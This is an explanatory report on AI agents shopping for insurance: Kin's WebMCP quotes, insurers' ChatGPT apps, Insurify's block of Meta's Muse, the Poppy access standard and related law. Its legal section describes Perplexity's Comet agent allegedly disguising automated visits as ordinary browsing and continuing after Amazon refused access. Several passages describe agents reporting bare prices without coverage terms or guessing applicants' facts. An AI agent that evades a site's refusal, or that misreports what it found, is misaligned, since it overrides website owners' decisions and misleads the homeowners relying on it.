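
Kin's Florida page shows a sample screen with three prices for a house with $385,000 of dwelling coverage, the most the policy would normally pay to rebuild it. Kin Basics costs $1,788 a year, Kin Plus $2,111 and Kin Premium $3,733. The screen also shows liability limits of $100,000, $300,000 and $500,000 for claims other people make against the homeowner. An AI agent that reports only one of the three prices as "Kin's price" has chosen a plan for the homeowner.

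Several other limits are usually set as percentages of the dwelling limit. Kin describes typical limits of 10% for detached structures, 50% for belongings and 20% for living expenses while the owner can't use the home. With a dwelling limit of $385,000, those would be $38,500, $192,500 and $77,000. A dwelling limit that is too low therefore reduces much of the other coverage.

Cutting the dwelling limit is also an easy way to make a quote look cheap. Kin warns against insuring a home for $280,000 when it would cost $400,000 to rebuild. Kin's average Florida premium in August 2026 was $1,976 for $350,000 of dwelling coverage, or about $5.65 per $1,000. At that rate, the lower limit would save roughly $680 a year and leave the owner $120,000 short if the house burned down. An AI agent that ranks quotes by premium alone would put the quote with too little coverage first.

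Storm deductibles are easy to overlook because they are often percentages. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Is Damage to My Roof Covered* describes one insurer whose wind or hail deductible can be 1% or 2% of the dwelling limit. For a house insured for $400,000, that is $4,000 or $8,000, even if the deductible for a kitchen fire is $1,000. Hurricane deductibles often work the same way.

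Policies also differ in how they pay for an old roof. Replacement cost coverage pays for a new one, while actual cash value coverage subtracts depreciation. Kin sells an add-on called a roof surfacing payment schedule that typically lowers the premium, according to NerdWallet's *Kin Home Insurance Review 2026*. In return, Kin pays only the actual cash value of a roof that wind or hail destroys. The add-on can be worthwhile for an owner who couldn't otherwise get coverage, but a homeowner who sees only the lower premium may not realise that Kin won't pay the full cost of a new roof.

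Like most home policies, Kin's standard Florida policy excludes flood damage, including damage from storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Customers can add flood coverage if Kin accepts the property. NerdWallet says this coverage can pay up to the full dwelling limit, whereas the federal flood program pays at most $250,000 for the building. A homeowner needs to know whether each quote includes flood coverage to compare them fairly.

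### Two similar prices, one storm

The two invented quotes below are for the same house, which has a 16-year-old shingle roof. A hurricane destroys the roof, which costs $30,000 to replace, and rain coming in causes another $20,000 of damage.

| | Quote A | Quote B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual premium | $3,000 | $2,900 |
| Dwelling limit | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Ordinary deductible | $2,500 | $2,500 |
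| Hurricane deductible | 2%, or $8,000 | 5%, or $20,000 |
| Payment for a roof of this age after wind damage | Full replacement cost | 40% of replacement cost |
| Loss that the policy recognises | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| Insurer pays after the deductible | $42,000 | $12,000 |
| Homeowner pays | $8,000 | $38,000 |

Quote B costs $100 less a year but pays $30,000 less after this storm. The roof terms account for $18,000 of the difference and the larger hurricane deductible for the other $12,000. On these numbers, the saving would outweigh the smaller payment only if such a storm came less than once in 300 years. Neither policy would pay for storm surge damage to the ground floor without flood coverage.

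A comparison showing only the premium, dwelling limit and ordinary deductible would make Quote B look like the better deal. For much the same reason, the marketplace Insurify objects to AI agents that show prices without terms. A useful comparison also needs at least the hurricane deductible, the roof payment terms and the flood coverage.

### What only the homeowner knows

An insurer can get many facts about a building from existing data, but it still has to ask how people live in it and what they can afford to lose. The table separates the two kinds of fact. The last column lists mistakes an AI agent could make, which are inferred rather than taken from Kin's tests.

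| Fact | Who can supply it | What an AI agent might guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year built, floor area, roof material | Property data, with the owner correcting errors | Little, if the insurer fills these in |
| Age of the roof | Permits or listings in some cases; otherwise the owner's receipts | The year of a repair, or the year the house was built |
| Past claims | Insurance records and the owner | "None", because the owner didn't mention any |
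| Main home, second home or rental | The owner | Main home |
| A business that brings visitors to the house | The owner | No business |
| A recent leak or a new wood-burning stove | The owner, or a later inspection | No change since the last records |
| Value of belongings | The owner | The usual 50% of the dwelling limit |
| Largest deductible the owner could pay | The owner | Whichever one gives the lowest premium |

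The age of the roof is probably the riskiest guess in the table. Kin collects roof age from its data sources but leaves it off the list of details it can almost always fill in. The answer also depends on a definition few homeowners know. Under Florida's rule, as Kin explains it, a full replacement resets the roof's age, but a repair to a small area doesn't. A homeowner who tells ChatGPT "we had the roof done in 2019" may mean either one. If the AI agent enters 2019 without asking which, it may record a 20-year-old roof as fairly new.

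Wrong guesses about how people use the house can matter just as much. Kin says that second homes may cost more to insure because a burst pipe can go unnoticed for weeks, and that some insurers won't cover a house where a business receives visitors. An insurer can't be sure of either use from an aerial photograph.

An insurer can make guessing less likely by letting its tool accept "unknown" as the year of the roof. The tool could then look up the year or return a price with a clear note that it depends on the roof's age. It could also return the main facts behind the price, such as "roof installed 2016, according to a building permit", so the homeowner could correct them before buying.

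## How do other insurers quote inside ChatGPT?

Most companies that show insurance prices in ChatGPT do it through a ChatGPT app instead of WebMCP.

Kin offers home insurance quotes through WebMCP on its own website, while Liberty Mutual launched car insurance quotes through a ChatGPT app. Each company computes prices with its own rating engine. The two are often mentioned together, as when Recamara wrote in October that Kin was joining Liberty Mutual in AI-assisted sales. Bolivar (2026) wrote in *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent* that Liberty Mutual sells both car and home insurance directly inside ChatGPT. However, Liberty Mutual (2026) announced only car insurance when it launched the app on 28 May, and its customers leave ChatGPT to buy.

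### How an app gets into ChatGPT

OpenAI opened ChatGPT app submissions to developers on 17 December 2025 and opened a directory where users can find the apps (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI now calls the apps plugins, so insurers' announcements use both names.

An insurer's app usually consists of an MCP server with a tool for pricing a car or a house, plus an optional display, such as a panel with three levels of coverage. The insurer then has to get the app through OpenAI's review:

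1. The company verifies its identity with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, reviewers may reject an app if the publisher's identity is unverified or doesn't match.
2. It uploads the app as a package, fixes any problems that automated checks find, and submits it for review. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to everything in the directory. The company also chooses the countries where the app will be available.
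3. Once OpenAI approves the app, the company decides when to publish it.

After that, OpenAI picks up changes to the company's server automatically, and eligible updates go live once they pass automated checks. So an insurer that files new rates can probably start using them in ChatGPT without resubmitting the app, because the change happens in its rating engine. Verifying a company's name is also a much smaller job than checking its insurance licences or prices.

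The user then has to find the app and connect it. Insurify's users open its page in the directory, select "Install plugin" and start a message with "@Insurify". MoneySuperMarket's customers search the directory for the company's name, according to FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds energy comparison to ChatGPT app*. This works well for someone who already has a company in mind, but is less useful to a shopper who just asks ChatGPT for cheap insurance.

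OpenAI is testing a way around this for local services. Its *Local services Get Quote conversion spec* describes a beta in which ChatGPT itself calls an approved partner's plugin when a user wants a quote. If OpenAI extended this to insurance, insurers would no longer need customers to look them up, but OpenAI would have much more say over which insurers a shopper hears about.

### The main launches of 2026

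| Date | Company | Product and territory | Price in ChatGPT | Where the customer buys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 February | Insurify | Car insurance comparison, United States | Estimates at first; real-time quotes in 11 states by August | Through Insurify at first; later through Insurify or on the carrier's website |
| 9 February | Tuio | Home insurance, Spain | Personalised quote | Outside the chat at launch, with purchase in the chat planned |
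| 28 May | Liberty Mutual | Car insurance, seven American states | Quote from its own rating engine | LibertyMutual.com |
| 3 August | Plymouth Rock | Home insurance, six north-eastern states | Real-time quotes at three coverage levels | Unclear whether in the chat or on its website |
| 2 December | MoneySuperMarket | Insurance comparison for OpenAI's personal AI agents, United Kingdom | Unclear | Unclear |

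Insurify's ChatGPT app became available on 9 February, according to ProgramBusiness' *Insurify Launches ChatGPT-Based Insurance Comparison Application* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) reported that the first version tailored its estimates to the driver's location, vehicle, age, credit, driving history and coverage needs. In August Insurify added real-time quotes and answers to questions about coverage. It planned to reach more than 40 states by the end of the year.

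Also on 9 February, Araullo (2026) reported in *OpenAI greenlights insurance quotes within ChatGPT* that OpenAI had approved Tuio's app. Tuio had about 45,000 customers at the time. Like Kin, it is an insurer only in the loose sense. It is a managing general agent, which sells and manages policies for a carrier that takes on the risk. The app collects the facts in conversation and returns the carrier's quote. In its launch announcement, carried in Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT* (2026), Tuio promised that customers would "soon" be able to buy policies in ChatGPT too. By September Tuio was also offering quotes through WebMCP, so an insurer can use both routes.

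Other companies have made different choices about how firm a price to give. Experian shows estimated car insurance rates. Simply Business, which sells insurance to small firms in the United States and Britain, gives an indicative price based on the type of business, its expected revenue and its ZIP code. It collects no personally identifiable information in ChatGPT and completes the quote on its own website, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Quoting Enters the AI Conversation Layer*. This protects the customer's privacy but makes the initial price less precise.

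The French broker APRIL has gone furthest towards selling insurance inside ChatGPT. *Why insurers are flocking to ChatGPT to win customers* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in June that APRIL's motor insurance app produces a quote based on real underwriting conditions and lets the user complete the purchase in the same flow. Neither Kin nor Liberty Mutual has reported doing that.

### Liberty Mutual's app

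Liberty Mutual tested a version of its app in public before the launch. Coverager's *Liberty Mutual experiments with ChatGPT integration for auto quotes* described screenshots from May in which users asked for a car quote, requested a summary of their vehicles and added drivers. ChatGPT showed an estimated monthly price and then sent them to Liberty Mutual's website. The opening screen also carried a warning that the company could share details from the chat with its affiliates and service providers, according to Insurtech Insights' *Liberty Mutual tests ChatGPT integration for auto insurance quotes*. The feature then disappeared, and neither report included a public explanation.

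Liberty Mutual's test had offered "quote estimates", but when the company launched the app on 28 May, it promised an "accurate, personalized quote" from its rating engine. It contrasted this with apps from some comparison sites, which it said appeared to give a range of expected prices. That was a reasonable contrast with Insurify in May, but less so after Insurify added real-time quotes in August.

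A driver who has connected the app answers a few questions and gets a quote in ChatGPT. They then go to LibertyMutual.com to finalise their coverage and bind the policy. The final premium can differ from the quote even if every answer was right, because the driver may choose a different deductible or more liability coverage on the website.

The link to the rating engine solves only part of the accuracy problem. *Liberty Mutual becomes first major US carrier to offer insurance quotes* (Recamara, 2026) raises the concern that ChatGPT still has to collect the facts correctly in conversation. Suppose a parent mentions that their teenage son "sometimes takes the car", and ChatGPT doesn't list him as a driver. The rating engine will then calculate a price that leaves him out. Kin's service has the same weakness, as the roof-age example showed, though an insurer can look up more about a house than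 about who drives a car.

Recamara also warned that customers may not understand what happens to personal details they type into ChatGPT instead of an insurer's own form, even with a notice on the screen. Another concern was that Liberty Mutual has to accept OpenAI's terms, its interface and any later change to its policies. Recamara also said nobody had yet tested how an insurer meets its regulatory duties to customers when another company runs the part they see.

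The app started in Arizona, Kentucky, Ohio, Missouri, New Mexico, Utah and Wisconsin, and Liberty Mutual planned to offer this kind of quoting in more than 40 states by the end of 2026. Rosanes still listed seven states in mid-June. August reports by Bolivar and Insurance Journal mention the app but don't give a newer count, so it is unclear how close Liberty Mutual was to its target in early December. All seven are on Insurify's August list of 11 states, but only Arizona and Missouri are among the 14 states where Kin sold home insurance as of June.

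### Plymouth Rock, Nsure and home insurance

Plymouth Rock's app is more like Kin's service than Liberty Mutual's is, because Plymouth Rock and Kin both give American homeowners a price from the insurer itself. Agency Checklists' *Plymouth Rock Unveils New Home Insurance Quoting Tool on ChatGPT* (2026) includes a screenshot of one customer's three monthly prices: $139 for "Good" coverage, $175 for "Better" and $218 for "Best". The "Best" plan costs $948 a year more than the "Good" plan. A list of coverages appears beside the prices, so the homeowner can compare the plans even if ChatGPT's summary mentions only the cheapest.

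It is harder to tell how much of the purchase happens in ChatGPT. In *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice*, Recamara (2026) wrote that homeowners can bind a quote without speaking to an insurance agent, but that would also be true if they bought the policy on Plymouth Rock's website. Agents still have a role. Plymouth Rock told Agency Checklists that agents can use its Home Policy Marketplace to buy policies sold through ChatGPT and service them as part of their own business.

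Nsure's app compares home insurance from several carriers, which is closer to what most shoppers want than a price from one company. When Coverager tried it, the app named Lemonade and Stillwater among the participating carriers but returned no quotes. One failed attempt is weak evidence of how well the app works in general, but it does show that a launch announcement doesn't guarantee a customer will get a price.

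### Who was first at what

Nearly every company in this market has claimed to be first at something. The claims mostly don't conflict, because each covers a different product, country or kind of company.

| Company and month | What it claims or others claim for it | What that covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insurify, February | First insurance app in OpenAI's directory | Any insurance app, including one from a marketplace |
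| Tuio, February | First app from an insurance provider | Companies that offer their own policies, in any country |
| MoneySuperMarket, February | First British financial services app in ChatGPT | British financial companies, including comparison sites |
| Aviva, March | First major British insurer to launch an app | Large insurers in Britain |
| Liberty Mutual, May | "First-of-its-kind" car quoting app backed by a carrier | Car insurance quotes from the carrier itself |
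| Plymouth Rock, August | First American carrier with real-time home quotes in ChatGPT | Home insurance from an American carrier, but not from a marketplace |
| Kin, October | First American home insurer to enable WebMCP for AI shopping | One technical way of offering a quote |

The MoneySuperMarket claim comes from Business News Wales' *MoneySuperMarket Launches The First UK Financial Services ChatGPT App* (2026). The Aviva claim comes from *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app* (2026), which Hughes wrote before the app went live.

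Only the two earliest claims may conflict. Araullo wrote that OpenAI had approved Insurify's app the week before Tuio's, while FinTech Global's *Tuio and WaniWani bring real-time home insurance quoting to ChatGPT* put Insurify's approval shortly after Tuio's. Tuio's claim holds either way, because Insurify is a marketplace, not an insurer. Insurify's claim to have the first insurance app of any kind is true only if its app reached the directory before Tuio's. The order mattered little to investors, as Casualty Actuarial Society's *STOCK SHOCK* links both launches to a sharp fall in insurance brokers' shares.

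In August, Plymouth Rock's chief executive, Bill Martin, went further than the company's formal claim and said it was the "only home insurance carrier" that could give customers these answers through ChatGPT. That was too broad if it included other countries, because Tuio had been quoting for homes in Spain since February. In the United States, the claim has been out of date since Kin's launch in October.

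### MoneySuperMarket and OpenAI's personal AI agents

MoneySuperMarket, a British comparison site, launched its ChatGPT app on 20 February with automated car insurance quotes for customers who sign in. It later added home and pet insurance, according to FinTech Global's *MoneySuperMarket adds capabilities to ChatGPT insurance app*. The comparison site promises the same prices and deals in the app as on its website.

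In December, MoneySuperMarket made a separate agreement with OpenAI. Visavadia (2026), in *MoneySuperMarket brings insurance price comparison to ChatGPT*, reported on 2 December that the company would bring its insurance comparison to dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents. On 29 September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* had described them as "always-on agents" that can keep working on a user's tasks. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026), dots reached Plus and Pro subscribers in Britain on the day of the agreement and can carry out tasks such as booking a flight without supervision.

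An always-on AI agent could suit insurance better than a single conversation does, because car and home policies usually renew every year and many people forget to compare prices before then. A dot could run the comparison a few weeks ahead and show the results, though neither company has confirmed that it will work this way. Elke Karskens, OpenAI's managing director in the UK, said in More About Advertising's *Santa's little helper?* that dots would do more of the legwork "while keeping people in control". OpenAI lists action review and approvals among its controls for dots, so a dot would probably ask before it bought a policy.

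The business side of the agreement is unclear. Tesco, Marks & Spencer and John Lewis were among the other launch partners, and Business Quarter's *British retailers explore AI-powered shopping channels* (2026) reported that the participating retailers had not disclosed financial terms or expected sales. MoneySuperMarket's rivals most need to know whether a dot will favour launch partners when somebody asks it to compare car insurance without naming a site.

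The next day, MoneySuperMarket's rival Compare the Market announced that it was launching an open protocol that AI agents can use to shop for insurance and other financial products (McGee, 2026, *Compare the Market launches AI agentic finance protocol*). The protocol is meant to set common rules for many AI agents, whereas MoneySuperMarket's agreement is with OpenAI alone.

### An app or a website as a place to sell

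An insurer needs OpenAI's approval to list an app, but it can add WebMCP tools to its own website without approval. That makes Kin somewhat less dependent on OpenAI than Liberty Mutual is, although OpenAI still decides which versions of ChatGPT can use website tools.

For customers, the main difference is how they get started. Connecting an app is an extra step that may not seem worthwhile for something people shop for once a year, but afterward they can return to the app by typing its name. Kin doesn't require a connection, but the homeowner or ChatGPT has to open its website first. An app therefore seems better for a company that customers already know, and a website for one that ChatGPT might find through a search. Kin is much less famous than Liberty Mutual, so it has more to gain from a website that AI agents can use easily when they come across it.

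An app's place in the directory will also be worth less as more insurers join. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* cites a report that more than 100 insurance apps were waiting to go live. Nobody is likely to connect 100 apps to compare prices. A marketplace app such as Insurify's compares many carriers at once, which may give it an advantage over single insurers' apps. An AI agent visiting open websites could in theory do the same, if the insurers allow it.

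The best public sales figures come from Insurify. In the six months after its app launched in February, visits from ChatGPT grew 151% and revenue from those visitors grew 212%, so revenue per visit rose roughly 24%. The share of new customers who said they had found Insurify through ChatGPT or another AI chat rose from 0.15% in early 2025 to 5.7% in the first six months of 2026. These are signs of real demand, but Insurify doesn't separate people who used the app from those who followed a link in an ordinary ChatGPT answer, and it doesn't give starting numbers for visits or revenue.

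According to Waniwani figures reported by Araullo, ChatGPT accounted for about 15% of website traffic when visitors said how they had arrived, but only 4% when software tracked them. Some of that gap could come from people who read about an insurer in ChatGPT and typed in its address later. Tracked visits alone may therefore understate ChatGPT's share, though surveys depend on customers remembering how they arrived.

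Evident, a company that tracks how insurers use AI, still considered the channel unproven after Liberty Mutual's launch, according to Insurance Journal. None of the launches has come with a comparison between sales through an app and sales through a website that AI agents can use. Tuio offers both, so it could compare them by tracking how many people get a quote each way and how many of them buy.

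An app also gives a company more control over how its prices appear. Insurify can design the comparison that ChatGPT users see, including the coverage details and payment schedules, but not the summary an outside AI agent writes after reading its website. That helps explain why Insurify serves customers through its ChatGPT app but blocks Meta's Muse from its website.

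## Why do some sellers block AI agents while Kin admits them?

Insurance sellers disagree about AI agents largely because they make money in different ways. An AI agent that gathers quotes from many websites competes with a marketplace such as Insurify, whose business is comparing prices, but it gives an insurer such as Kin another way to reach homeowners. The disagreement became public in September 2026, about two weeks after Meta launched Muse.

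### How Muse shops

Muse is a personal AI agent that people talk to in a chat. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, it runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, where it operates a browser that the user can watch. A homeowner could use a phone to ask Muse for cheaper insurance, then leave it to visit the websites.

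Meta offers a free version of Muse and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and expects the free version to be enough for most people. A homeowner therefore has little reason not to send Muse to twenty insurers' sites, more than most people would visit themselves. Muse carries no advertising, but Meta told Axios it was exploring ways to earn money from commerce.

A separate system called Sentinel checks Muse's proposed online actions and allows them, blocks them or asks the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a set period. These controls protect the user but don't let the website decide what Muse may do. Deloitte similarly says that AI agents in general can already use insurers' websites, whether or not the insurers have prepared for them.

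### From the first block to the December openings

Amazon was the first big seller to shut out Muse, Meta's AI agent. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reported on 22 September that Amazon had stopped its customers from shopping with Muse after Meta refused requests to remove the agent from the store. Resy, a restaurant booking service, had also made clear that it would delete the accounts of people who used automated agents.

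Insurify (2026) announced on 23 September that it had blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, from its comparison platform. A spokesperson said the same standard would apply to any AI agent (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). Insurify was willing to work with Meta on an integration that met its standards for privacy, security and informed consumer choice.

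A week later, on 30 September, Kin said Muse could shop on its website. Kin opened the statement by contrasting itself with the insurance companies and marketplaces that were moving to block AI agents. Kin may well have believed in open access already, but Insurify's announcement gave it a good opportunity to advertise that position.

In October the argument shifted from whether to admit AI agents to how to admit them. Sierra, which builds AI agents for companies' customer service, announced a shared standard with Meta on 6 October. The standard, nicknamed Poppy, sets rules for how a person's AI agent logs in to a company's site and what it can do there. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the home finance company Rocket among the partners.

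Three days later, Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining Sierra and other technology companies to shape AI insurance shopping. This was probably the same project. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), poppy.md's independent tracker of the standard, records that Sierra published a first draft that day and added 35 design partners, including OpenAI. If it was the same project, Insurify went in 16 days from blocking Meta's AI agent to working on a standard that Meta had co-founded.

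By 3 December the American comparison sites Insurify and The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal AI agents. PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported that agents could compare quotes and shop there, with conditions. Buddy, an insurance technology company, let AI agents get quotes, bind policies and pay, but only in early access. Lemonade, a digital insurer, was preparing to support personal AI agents.

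It is unclear whether Insurify's opening includes Muse, or exactly which conditions Insurify and The Zebra attached. The best guide to Insurify's conditions is its September demands, so an AI agent would presumably have to pass on a quote's terms along with its price and leave the customer in control of the choice. Insurify could plausibly readmit Muse by adopting the Poppy standard, since Sierra released version 1.0 on 13 November and switched it on for everyone who uses Muse. That would be a natural result of joining Sierra's group, but neither Insurify nor Sierra has confirmed it.

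### Insurify's case against Muse

Insurify complained that Muse presented the price without the limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility rules and disclosures. "An insurance quote is an offer of coverage, not just a price," the spokesperson told Hemenway. Giorgos Zacharia, Insurify's co-founder and co-chief executive, said a list of bare prices served neither the consumer nor the carrier.

The phrase "offer of coverage" is a little strong, because an insurer can still change a quote after its final checks. But Insurify is right that a premium means little without the terms. In the earlier example of two similar quotes, the one that cost $100 less a year would have left the homeowner $30,000 worse off after one hurricane.

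The evidence about Muse is the weaker part of the case. Hemenway's report includes no example of an answer from Muse and no count of how often it left out a deductible. Kin's reported tests cover how few questions Muse asked, not which terms it showed. Muse may also list prices when someone asks for the cheapest car insurance but give a fuller answer when someone asks which policy is best. A fair test would give Muse the same 50 requests in both forms and record which terms appeared in each reply.

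Even if Muse did leave out the terms, blocking it doesn't ensure that shoppers see them. Instead of going to Insurify and reading the deductibles there, shoppers may let Muse compare prices from sites that still admit it, and those prices may come without terms too. Insurify has a stronger argument based on its own responsibility as a licensed seller. It has built consumer safeguards into its site, and it can't apply them to a summary that Meta's software writes elsewhere.

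### Kin's case for admitting it

Kin admits AI agents because people already use them to shop, and it wants to make this easy for them. In October, Kin presented WebMCP as a continuation of its welcome to Muse.

For homeowners, the main benefit is that an AI agent can include Kin's price in its comparison. When an insurer or marketplace blocks agents, its prices are missing, and the shopper may not know. If Muse tries five sites and two block it, the cheapest policy it reports is only the cheapest from the other three.

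But admitting Muse doesn't resolve Insurify's objection. Before Kin offered tools that return the terms in a structured form, Muse presumably had to read the quote from Kin's ordinary pages, and nothing required it to report everything on them. Even with a tool, the AI agent writes the summary, and Kin's reported statements don't include a rule that it must show the hurricane deductible or the roof payment terms.

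Kin also has less reason than a marketplace to worry about agents reporting prices without coverage details, at least when Kin's price looks good. If Muse reports only the cheapest of Kin's three plans, Kin may win the customer on price. But reporting price alone would hurt Kin when a rival's quote is lower only because it would insure the house for too little.

### What each company earns

Insurify says it earns a commission only if the customer buys a policy based on its quotes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people compare prices on a marketplace, 50 of them buy, and the marketplace earns $100 per purchase, or $5,000 in total. If an AI agent runs the same 1,000 comparisons, and 30 of the 50 buyers go straight to the insurer's own website once they know which one is cheapest, the marketplace earns $2,000 for producing the same number of quotes.

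The insurers in that example could be better off, because they would gain 30 customers without paying a commission. Insurify's claim that the block protects insurers is therefore only partly convincing. The block may protect them from misleading comparisons, but it also keeps them paying Insurify for customers an AI agent might have sent for free.

Insurify was also planning a rival product. When it appointed Jake Bouvrie as its first chief AI officer, it said it would launch a "fully agentic" insurance shopping service later in the year. It already had its own ChatGPT app, so it was objecting to an agent that took its comparisons without accepting its terms, rather than to AI agents in general.

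None of this proves that Insurify's concern about consumers was a pretext. The company named the changes it wanted, offered to work with Meta and opened its marketplace within about ten weeks. One would expect these actions from a company that was sincere, but also from one that wanted to bargain over access. The two explanations differ on whether Insurify would let an AI agent show its quotes in full, with every deductible, beside a cheaper quote from an insurer's own website. That would fully satisfy the consumer argument but still cost Insurify commissions.

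Kin sells its own policies and has no comparison business to protect, so it earns from a customer whether they come from ChatGPT, Muse or a search engine. As a lesser-known insurer, it also benefits from software that checks many sites regardless of brand. Kin gains more from admitting AI agents when rivals block them, because its quote then competes with fewer others.

Admitting AI agents still carries risks for Kin. An insurer may have to pay for data each time it prices a house, even when an AI agent requests the quote for someone who is barely interested. A competitor could also send software posing as a shopper to collect Kin's prices for thousands of invented applications. In the longer term, Kin could become an anonymous supplier. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) argued that if AI agents compare offers in seconds, brand and loyalty matter less, and the business may end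 up as "a fulfilment endpoint" while the AI agent owns the customer relationship. That would matter most to an insurer with a well-known name and loyal customers, which may be why a smaller one is more willing to take the risk.

### How a website keeps AI agents out or lets them in

Blocking and admitting are each a matter of degree, and most sites can combine several methods.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
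| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of use | The site forbids automated visits or allows them on conditions | The site has to find the offender and then close an account or sue |
| robots.txt | A public file lists software that should stay away | Compliance is voluntary |
| Bot detection | The site compares a visitor's internet address, browser and behaviour with those of ordinary people | It can miss a disguised AI agent and block a real customer |
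| Identified AI agents | The AI agent proves who operates it, for example with a digital signature | It works only for AI agents that take part |
| Offered tools | The site gives AI agents functions made for them | Other AI agents may keep clicking through the pages |

Amazon used robots.txt to block ChatGPT in 2025, after OpenAI introduced a shopping research feature. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* gave a commercial reason for the move, which is that Amazon may lose its place as the site where people start shopping if they begin with an AI agent. Insurify is in a similar position, since both companies profit from being the place where customers compare options.

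Terms of use can also permit AI agents. Major merchants have started to treat a purchase by an authorised AI agent as the customer's own, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents create new liability questions for insurers*. Admitting agents is then safer for the seller, because the customer can't later deny responsibility for an order just because software placed it.

Websites should be able to detect Muse fairly easily because it runs in Meta's cloud, and its visits probably come from data centre addresses instead of home internet connections. The browser in ChatGPT's desktop app runs on the user's own computer, so its traffic may look more like a person's. A site that relies on bot detection could therefore block Muse and admit ChatGPT without deciding which is better for its customers.

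Poppy is meant to replace this guessing with stated permissions. A company publishes a small file on its website with instructions for how AI agents can connect and sign in. An agent can begin as a guest. If a task needs the customer's account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the agent can only read the account or also make changes. The company decides whether the agent works through its web pages, direct software connections such as MCP, or the company's own AI agent.

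Personal Agent Protocol's website gives the example of a hotel that lets any AI agent search for rooms. The agent can see a guest's reservations only after the guest signs in, and it can book only with the guest's approval. An insurer could similarly give a quote to any AI agent, show a saved policy after sign-in, and require the homeowner's approval before binding a policy.

However, Poppy mainly controls access, and Insurify's original complaint was about presentation. Muse could have permission to read a quote and still omit the deductible. Insurify could make omissions less likely by having Muse deal with Insurify's own AI agent, which would include the terms in every answer, but Muse could still leave them out of what it tells its user. A contract with Meta could set a stricter rule. Neely raised the related problem that a standard can determine who gets access without determining who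 is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes.

The rollout has also been untidy. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a guide for Korean developers, reported that Muse looks for a Poppy file first on every site it visits and that Shopify publishes one automatically for every shop. But when its writer checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four still had files for version 0.4, which an AI agent that supported only version 1.0 couldn't use. Payments tied to a customer's approval were still listed as future work.

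### Can a seller legally shut out a customer's AI agent?

American law generally lets a private business decide which software may use its website, so Insurify didn't need a court's permission to block Muse. The law is less settled when a customer has authorised an AI agent, the business has refused it access, and the agent uses the website anyway.

The main case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which Amazon filed in federal court in California in November 2025. It concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, with a built-in AI agent that could sign in to a user's Amazon account and shop. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. It accused Perplexity of disguising Comet's automated visits as ordinary Chrome browsing and of continuing after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an AI agent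 working for a user should have the same access as that user, and that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising business.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because a customer's permission to use an account isn't the same as Amazon's permission. The order barred Perplexity's Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, soon put the order on hold while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause. No court had issued a final judgment as of March, and the appeal may have progressed since.

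The judge's reasoning follows a 2016 Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent, but the court held that the company broke the federal law by continuing after Facebook formally demanded that it stop. On that view, a website's clear refusal matters more than the user's consent. Amazon's requests to Meta about Muse and Insurify's public announcement would both count as clear refusals.

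Unlike an Amazon shopper, someone seeking a first insurance quote often has no account or password. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that the federal hacking law likely doesn't cover collecting data from pages open to everyone. An insurer's public quote form looks closer to those pages than to a private Amazon account, although the price it returns is personal to the applicant. If an AI agent got around Insurify's block, Insurify might therefore have a weaker case under the hacking law than Amazon would. It could still sue for breach of its terms of use if the agent's operator or the user had agreed to them. LinkedIn later won that kind of claim against hiQ.

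Kin largely avoided the problem by publicly inviting Muse, which gives Meta a good defence against any claim of unauthorised access. The invitation covers shopping for insurance, so it would be a poor defence for someone who used an AI agent to request quotes for thousands of invented houses and copy Kin's prices.

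## Who is responsible in law when an AI agent helps choose a policy?

If an AI agent enters a wrong fact on an insurance application, the homeowner will usually bear the loss. Courts in several states hold customers to what they sign, even when an insurance agent filled in the form. It is much less clear whether the company behind the AI agent owes the homeowner anything, or whether it needs an insurance licence to give advice.

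### What the licensing laws cover

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the chief insurance regulators of the states, writes model laws that take effect only where a state adopts them. NAIC's *Producer Licensing Model Act* (2005) requires a licence for three activities:

- To "sell" is to exchange an insurance contract "for money or its equivalent" on an insurer's behalf.
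- To "solicit" is to attempt a sale, or to ask or urge someone to apply for "a particular kind of insurance from a particular company".
- To "negotiate" is to discuss the benefits or terms of a particular contract with a buyer, or give advice on them. This counts only if the person doing it also sells insurance or "obtains insurance from insurers for purchasers".

The act applies to individuals and business entities. ChatGPT is neither, so the question is whether OpenAI needs a licence. An insurer doesn't need one to sell its own policies, but that exemption doesn't cover its affiliates or employees. Kin sells for two exchanges, so it presumably relies on agency licences instead.

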